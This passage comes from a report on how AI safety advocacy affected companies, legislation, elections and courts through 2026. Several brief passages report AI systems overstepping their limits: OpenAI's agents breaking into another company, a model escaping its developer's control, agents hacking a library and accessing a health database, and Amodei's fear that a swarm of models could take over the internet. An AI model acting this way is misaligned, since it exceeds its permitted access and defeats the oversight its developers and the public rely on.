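A group that publishes grades has no such official to support it and has to hope that customers, employees or legislators will act on them. The Future of Life Institute has asked panels of outside experts to grade developers since December 2024. Seven experts assessed nine companies for its summer 2026 index, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). They used 37 indicators in six areas, according to TIC's en la Web's *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (2026). The grades of six companies since the index began are below.

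| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D | F |

The institute changed its indicators between editions, so small changes in a company's grade mean little. Meta's grade has risen the most. It published a safety framework two months after receiving an F, but it had promised governments such a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the index existed. xAI's grade has fallen to an F, which suggests that the company is not very concerned about a bad grade.

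A company can also keep its grade while loosening its promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Five months later it still had the highest grade and led in five of the six areas, although Krishan noted that the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements". Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with existential threats. Ranking first in such an industry is good publicity and may take some pressure off the leader.

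TIC's en la Web blamed the poor marks on companies withdrawing commitments they had once used to win trust. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) also reported, citing a third-party review, that leading companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. If these accounts are right, two years of grading did not stop developers from dropping commitments that became inconvenient.

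In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They scored each company on what it had published about keeping eight promises. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

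A company scored zero in this study if it had disclosed nothing relevant, though it may still guard its weights well. The quickest way to raise a score is therefore to publish more documents, which helps outsiders but does not necessarily make a model safer.

The Midas Project makes narrower complaints, each about one company and one promise, and these are easier to judge. In May 2025 it pointed out that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. xAI published one in August, but in the meantime it had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which requires a framework, so it had another reason to publish.

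In February 2026 the Midas Project made a more serious accusation, that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the Midas Project said that rating triggered the requirement. OpenAI said it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act by itself for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The complaint led only to this dispute over wording, and the model stayed on the market. OpenAI would have lost customers by withdrawing it, whereas xAI's late document took some staff time.

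### Marches and hunger strikes

Protesters outside company offices have usually asked for much more than a document. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an American activist, went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI, but Anthropic carried on.

Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office the same week, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi made a smaller demand, asking Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other developers did too. In March 2026 about 200 people marched between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to make a similar request.

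By then Hassabis had gone some way towards it. In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked him whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. The hunger strikers may have helped make that an obvious question. But Hassabis had been calling for caution for years, and he had not committed to anything until all his rivals agreed.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 despite protests at its headquarters. Police arrested demonstrators there that day, as Pho (2026) reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*. AI researchers were among the protesters, according to Katsuyama (2026) in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

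Four days later Elliot Callender, who is 22, started a hunger strike at the same building. He wanted Anthropic to "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself), according to Davis (2026) in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. He also wanted the company to stop developing AI altogether and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. He had eight conditions and promised to end the strike if any one was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026).

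One of the eight demands was for a warning that AI "might kill everyone". This would be far easier for Anthropic to meet than the others, since the company had already listed human extinction among the risks in its share prospectus. But Callender was still on strike on 2 December, his tenth day (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

On the eighth day of Callender's hunger strike, Anthropic announced a limit on its use of AI to improve AI. The timing suggests that the strike did not prompt the limit. Anthropic announced at the same time that it had postponed a training run due to start in November, and it had already used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. It must have made at least the decision to postpone the run before Callender stopped eating.

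### Chatbots and children

Companies have changed their products fastest over harm to children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Tech Justice Law helped bring the case. The company announced new protections for minors the day she sued. It argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output, but in May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

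In September 2025 Heat Initiative and another group, ParentsTogether Action, published the results of a test in which adults posing as children talked to Character.AI's chatbots for 50 hours. The groups counted 669 harmful exchanges, about one every four and a half minutes. On 28 October two senators proposed a ban on AI companions for minors. The next day Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 within a month.

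The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The company promised parental controls a week later and introduced them on 29 September. Also that August, Reuters published internal Meta rules that had allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training the chatbots to avoid romantic talk and discussions of self-harm with teenagers.

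All three companies were under pressure from several sides. In August, 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety, and in September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, ordered seven companies to provide information about their chatbots. OpenAI had probably begun work on some of its features before the Raines sued, because few companies can build such controls in a month. But all three made changes within days or weeks of a lawsuit, an exposé or a bill, so outside pressure almost certainly affected the timing.

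It is harder to tell how much of this change came from advocacy groups and how much from grieving parents, journalists and officials. Unlike people campaigning about extinction risk, Garcia and the Raines could each point to a specific person whom a product had allegedly harmed, and could claim damages under existing law. They also asked for changes that a developer could make without slowing its research or falling behind a rival. Even Character.AI's ban, the most drastic of these measures, affected less than 10% of its users.

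The companies also kept their concessions narrow. After campaigners had won a more cautious ChatGPT for teenagers, Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would soon relax the product's restrictions for adults. He said this was because the company had mitigated serious mental health problems and now had new tools.

### Developers' own calls to slow down

In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers began to ask for something closer to what the campaigners wanted, though their staff spoke up first. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask their employers to slow down. The statement came out soon after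 OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the two.

On 11 September Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Altman then publicly backed the idea and accepted that it would have downsides, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

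Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had shown how a swarm of models could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators, which it could do alone. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices.

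Anthropic's chief executive may also have had a commercial reason to ask everyone to go slower. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political scientist Dave Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares at the time. A leader loses less than its rivals if the whole field slows down. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht complained instead that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice.

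On 30 November, Amodei gave some of the missing detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the wait as experimental. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the shorter wait to competition and investor pressure.

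A 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 14 days, because researchers can go on working with the previous one. Suppose a new model would let them work *s* times as fast, and they have to wait *w* days before using it. As long as the next model takes longer than that to build, the delay is

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*).

If the new model would speed up a developer's research by 25%, waiting 14 days to use it delays that research by 2.8 days, and waiting 90 days delays it by 18. If the model would double the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule probably slows developers only a little for now, but it restrains them more as AI takes over more of the research, which is when Amodei thinks restraint matters most.

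The postponed training run is a larger change. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Staff spent some of that time on security work that Anthropic would have needed anyway, so the delay set it back by less than six weeks. Investors did not seem alarmed. The shares were up about 8% early that day, though other news may explain the rise.

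Anthropic's delay is the most expensive step towards slower development that any frontier developer has announced without having had an accident of its own. OpenAI paused in September after one of its models escaped, whereas Amodei said that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. In his two essays, he gives the campaigners no credit. He mentions the 2023 letter only to disagree with it, and he still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Events, employees and Anthropic's own beliefs account for most of what happened. METR probably had more influence than any campaigning group, because it had investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents and Amodei drew on its findings.

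Amodei expects good practices to spread through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice named. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but thinks some candidates might name a safety practice mainly to please Anthropic. He also considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

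It is too early to say whether other developers will copy the waiting period. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up. The plan is for developers to act together, and OpenAI gives up nothing until others sign. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals for legislation have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

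### How companies have fought back

Developers have also responded to pressure by making it more expensive for critics to apply. During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas for documents to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI, which wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI had asked his group to identify every journalist, congressional office and former OpenAI employee it had talked to about the company's restructuring.

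Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was paying for that. This is a reasonable argument for asking about Musk's money, since he had given the Future of Life Institute millions of dollars. But it does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about SB 53, a bill unrelated to the lawsuit, or the Midas Project's contacts with the press.

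A subpoena costs a company with OpenAI's resources almost nothing, while a nonprofit with a handful of staff has to find a lawyer. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover his organisation. But the tactic also embarrassed OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and added that saying so might put his career at risk. Encode and the Midas Project kept campaigning, and SB 53 became law, but any groups that the subpoenas frightened into silence would be much harder to find.

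OpenAI forcefully defended itself against the Raine family's lawsuit over their son's death. OpenAI's lawyers asked the family for a list of everyone who had attended his memorial service, according to the Financial Times. In November 2025 the company argued in court that the son had broken ChatGPT's terms of use. OpenAI had introduced parental controls a month after the family sued, and it advertised them while fighting the family's claim for damages.

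### Which demands succeeded

| Demand | What companies did | Cost to the company | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause (2023) | Kept training; made voluntary commitments | None from pausing | Government pressure for the commitments |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI (2024–25) | OpenAI dropped its plan and accepted conditions | Little money; some freedom for managers | Two attorneys general; Musk's lawsuit |
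| Better grades and kept promises (2024–26) | Published some documents; withdrew other promises | Small | Promises to governments; the EU's code |
| Halt or conditional pause, from protesters (2025–26) | Hassabis gave conditional support | None so far | An interviewer's question; his existing views |
| Safer chatbots for children (2024–26) | Added parental controls; Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat | A small share of use | Families' lawsuits; journalists; regulators |
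| Slower development (2026) | Anthropic delayed training and set a 14-day wait | Up to six weeks' progress | Employees; OpenAI's incident; commercial interest |

Outsiders had the most success when they asked for something specific and a court or an official could penalize a company for refusing. In the disputes over OpenAI's structure and children's chatbots, advocacy groups mainly helped by bringing evidence and arguments to those courts and officials. Companies responded to letters, grades and protests aimed directly at them with statements and documents. Supporters of outside pressure would predict roughly this pattern, except that much of the pressure came from state officials and bereaved parents.

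Anthropic's delay fits better with the view that change comes from inside companies. Anthropic is the developer best known for safety-minded staff, and it acted first, without an official order. But it had dropped its pledge on safeguards only nine months earlier, and it can shorten a voluntary delay whenever a rival gets too close. No outsider has yet forced a frontier developer to slow down, though the four groups that sued in November are asking a court to do so.

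## What advocacy has changed in law, elections and the courts

A developer can cancel a voluntary delay whenever it wants, so many advocacy groups want laws that bind every company at once. By early December 2026, they had helped pass safety laws in California and New York and helped stop Congress from overriding such laws, but Congress had passed no legislation on the most capable models.

### Early gains that did not last

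In November 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed a non-binding declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". When France hosted the third summit in the series in February 2025, it emphasized investment, and the American and British governments refused to sign the closing statement.

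President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the Bletchley summit, had more force. It required developers to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. But because it was an executive order, President Trump could cancel it without a vote in Congress, and he did so on his first day back in office.

### California's two bills

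State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode and Economic Security Project Action, a group that campaigns against concentrated economic power. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill, helps write it and campaigns for it, so the advocates had about as much influence over the first draft as outside groups can have.

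The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their makers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Wiener gave up several provisions to get the bill through. In August 2024, after Anthropic asked for changes, he removed a planned state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying in safety documents. He also let the attorney general sue over careless practices only if they had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. The legislature passed this version, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House.

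Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models and companies. This suggests that he objected more to what SB 1047 would have required of developers than to which developers it covered.

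Between the two bills, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener built SB 53 on their report, which favoured disclosure. Encode and Economic Security Project Action sponsored this bill too, joined by the Secure AI Project. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, describe each new model's risks when they release it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The advocates lost the duty of care, the shutdown requirement and the outside audits. An early version of SB 53 would have restored the audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them.

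Most of the companies that SB 53 covers had already published safety frameworks, so the law mainly changed the consequences of breaking them. Developers previously risked only bad publicity, but now the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is still a small sum for these companies, since even one with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for the law's full duties, takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

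### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, written by assemblyman Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of causing 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

In December 2025, New York governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would later replace much of it with wording close to that of California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and gained a new state office to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

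| Text | Developers with the main duties | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Makers of models costing over $100 million to train | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe; shutdown ability; yearly outside audit | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million |
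| RAISE, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Over $100 million spent on training | Publish a safety plan; release no model that creates an unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million; $30 million for repeat violations |
| RAISE, as Hochul agreed to sign it | Revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

Advocates in both states kept the disclosure rules but lost the rules that could have delayed a product. Each governor could block the bill alone, so companies that objected to those rules needed to persuade only the governor.

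### The fight over preemption

Once states began to pass AI laws, the industry and its allies asked Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives added a ten-year block on state AI laws to a large budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the block as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years. She abandoned the deal after child-safety groups and others objected that the shorter block would still stop states from protecting people.

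The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the block. That margin overstates how much senators disliked preemption, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he had lost. The AI safety groups were also only part of the opposition. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the block, and they had their own reason to defend state powers.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn but failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order was signed, and Hochul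 signed the RAISE Act anyway.

In 2026 the debate turned to what Congress should offer in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to undergo independent evaluation for catastrophic risk by evaluators who meet federal standards. In exchange, it would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but not child-safety laws. In September, 20 organisations, from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked senators to write binding national standards that states could still exceed.

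### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's draft of a federal law, which the company had been circulating privately. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and had for years asked for national rules, so safety advocates expected something strong. Many thought the draft was worse than having no federal law.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). OpenAI's agents killed nobody when they broke into another company in July, so under this rule officials could have blocked the model behind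 them only by showing that far worse harm was foreseeable and imminent.

The Commerce Department would have to make that case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would owe no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use.

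Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both rely on independent evaluators, but the draft sets no standards for them. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. A developer could choose its evaluator and pay for the work, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That condition would stop a developer from paying extra for a good report, but the developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

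The two bills would override mostly the same state laws. Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The draft also wouldn't let the Commerce Department raise the standards later. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent auditing of AI, argued that a federal law that replaces state laws should at least be able to change as AI does. Hashim, however, preferred the draft to the FRONTIER Act in its rules on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

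In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). That gave Anthropic reason to fear official power over its models, and it could reasonably want a judge to check the department's decisions. But the draft's protections for developers would apply even when the department was right.

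Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted and answered point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into bill text and left out newer ones, such as Amodei's proposals for slowing development. He took the damage thresholds from California law. He defended the role of the courts by comparing it with workplace safety law, where inspectors also go to a judge in an emergency.

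Mowshowitz answered that an inspector can get a temporary order against an employer without warning. He wanted the same for AI, so that officials could withdraw a model immediately and argue about it afterwards, since some mistakes might be impossible to undo. He also noted that the government might know little about a model beyond what the developer's chosen evaluator reported.

Cimino agreed to rewrite the section on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". The new wording would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut its models down. He promised only more discussion on blocking and the damage thresholds. The critics almost certainly caused this concession, because Anthropic had been showing the draft to congressional offices without changing these parts and gave way within days of the leak. It was a small concession, since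 the draft was not yet law and rewording it changed nothing about how Anthropic builds its models.

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December. Unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Money in the midterm elections

The groups and the companies also fought over who would sit in the new Congress, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on an election if they do not coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light national rules that override the states', raised more than $140 million (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Its founders modelled it on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that rewards friendly politicians and spends heavily against hostile ones.

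Public First formed to oppose it. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm on the condition that none of it be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The network's super PACs raised their money separately, including $1 million from Amodei. A newer committee, Guardrails Alliance, drew on technology workers and unions and started in June with $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*).

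The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, in which Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, ran. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. Sledge found that the race accounted for more than 40% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries.

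After that the industry avoided competitive races. By late October only 5% of AI committees' direct spending had gone to general election contests that either party could win. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from technology workers, as Curi reported. This is one of the clearest setbacks campaigners have caused the industry's political operation, although it affected a rich donor rather than OpenAI.

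In October, Guardrails Action, part of the same campaign as Guardrails Alliance, wrote to politicians to demand that they commit to safety regulation. According to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026), those who refused would face "active, mobilized opposition". The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future supported.

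Pro-safety committees outspent the industry's across the whole campaign, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million as of 6 November, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. These totals include only declared spending on candidates. Rouhandeh (2026) warned in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* that political nonprofits that keep their donors secret may have spent much more.

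| Network | Main supporters | General election results in Gage's count |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz's founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and its researchers | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers; teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
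| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Results like these impress politicians but are easy to misread. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A committee can therefore improve its record by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway.

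The pro-safety committees had a different advantage, because most of the people they opposed were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together both opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so their 11 victories came against ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat who lost to a challenger from his left and had almost lost to a different one in 2022.

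The two main AI networks backed opposing candidates in one Florida House race. Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican backed by Public First, Scott Singer. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". A candidate's party predicted these results much better than which side of the AI dispute paid for the advertising.

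Voters approved local measures against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, in 40 of 41 places. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thought that anger about data centres had helped the Democrats win. But people can oppose a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills or the landscape without having a view on whether AI could escape human control.

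Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures. Gage cited an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Both can be true, since many of these voters would have chosen the same party anyway. The pro-safety groups still gained from the election. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Pelosi's old seat with Public First's support, and members of Congress now have less reason to fear the industry's money.

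### What the new Congress can pass

Hashim expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in early 2027, perhaps one that requires the government to test and approve the most powerful models. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so if the Democrats win the 56 seats that looked possible on the morning after the election, they will need four Republicans. Trump's opinion matters a great deal because overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and, with the Democrats at 261 seats in the House, another 29 votes there.

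Trump's views on AI shifted during the autumn, though not consistently. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Three weeks later he announced a task force on AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). He has become more willing to discuss AI's dangers, but he has not promised to sign anything.

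Incidents probably influenced Washington more than any campaign did. Advocates had made much the same arguments about frontier models since 2023, and the prospects for a strong law improved sharply only after OpenAI's agents broke into another company and employees began to warn the public. Yet Obernolte and Trahan had circulated a draft of the FRONTIER Act in June, before the break-in. Advocates had also been asking for outside checks on developers since SB 1047, so legislators did not have to come up with a response in a hurry.

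Industry lobbying has had the most effect on the details of legislation. Companies helped weaken or defeat the strongest provisions in California and New York, where Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office, so a Democratic Congress will not necessarily protect such provisions either. But lobbyists lost on federal preemption, even with a Republican president and Congress on their side, when children's groups, governors and attorneys general joined the safety groups in opposing it.

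### The lawsuit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models, which no legislature had done. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until early 2026.

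The groups are suing the companies under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws by arguing that breaking them is also an unlawful way to compete. According to Swenson, the groups accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. That is close to California's definition of a nuisance. A group of Californian cities and counties won a nuisance claim against former makers of lead paint.

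Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July break-in, which OpenAI discovered only days later. It then lists attempts by AI agents to hack a university library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Much of the rest of its introduction consists of the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The groups argue that the companies know they cannot control their systems and are building stronger ones anyway.

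To sue, the groups must show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. They say they had to divert staff and resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The groups must also show that they spent the resources on something other than preparing this lawsuit. They would find it harder to sue in federal court, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". This gives them a strong reason to stay in state court.

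They also need separate evidence against each company. The incidents that open the complaint involve models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those incidents may not be enough to stop Meta from training a model. An executive's warning about the future is also weaker evidence than past harm. The companies can answer that they give such warnings because they take safety seriously, and that no law forbids building something whose long-term risks are uncertain.

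The size of the request may be the greatest obstacle. California courts can decline an unfair competition case that would require them to decide complicated economic policy, and a judge may well think that Congress should decide whether a whole industry stops. The judge could instead order something narrower, such as keeping agents disconnected from the internet during dangerous tests. The groups would receive no money for such a partial victory because they cannot win damages under this law.

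Even a small chance of such an expensive order gives the companies a reason to offer safer testing in a settlement, though they may prefer to spend the money on lawyers. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so none of the five had to answer before 12 December. The court is unlikely to decide before 2027 whether the groups can sue.

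## What advocacy has changed in public opinion

Legislators pay attention to what voters want, so advocacy groups cite opinion polls when they ask for stricter rules. American polls show that worry about AI jumped in 2023 and that most people want more regulation, but it is much harder to tell how much the groups contributed to these views.

### How worried people are

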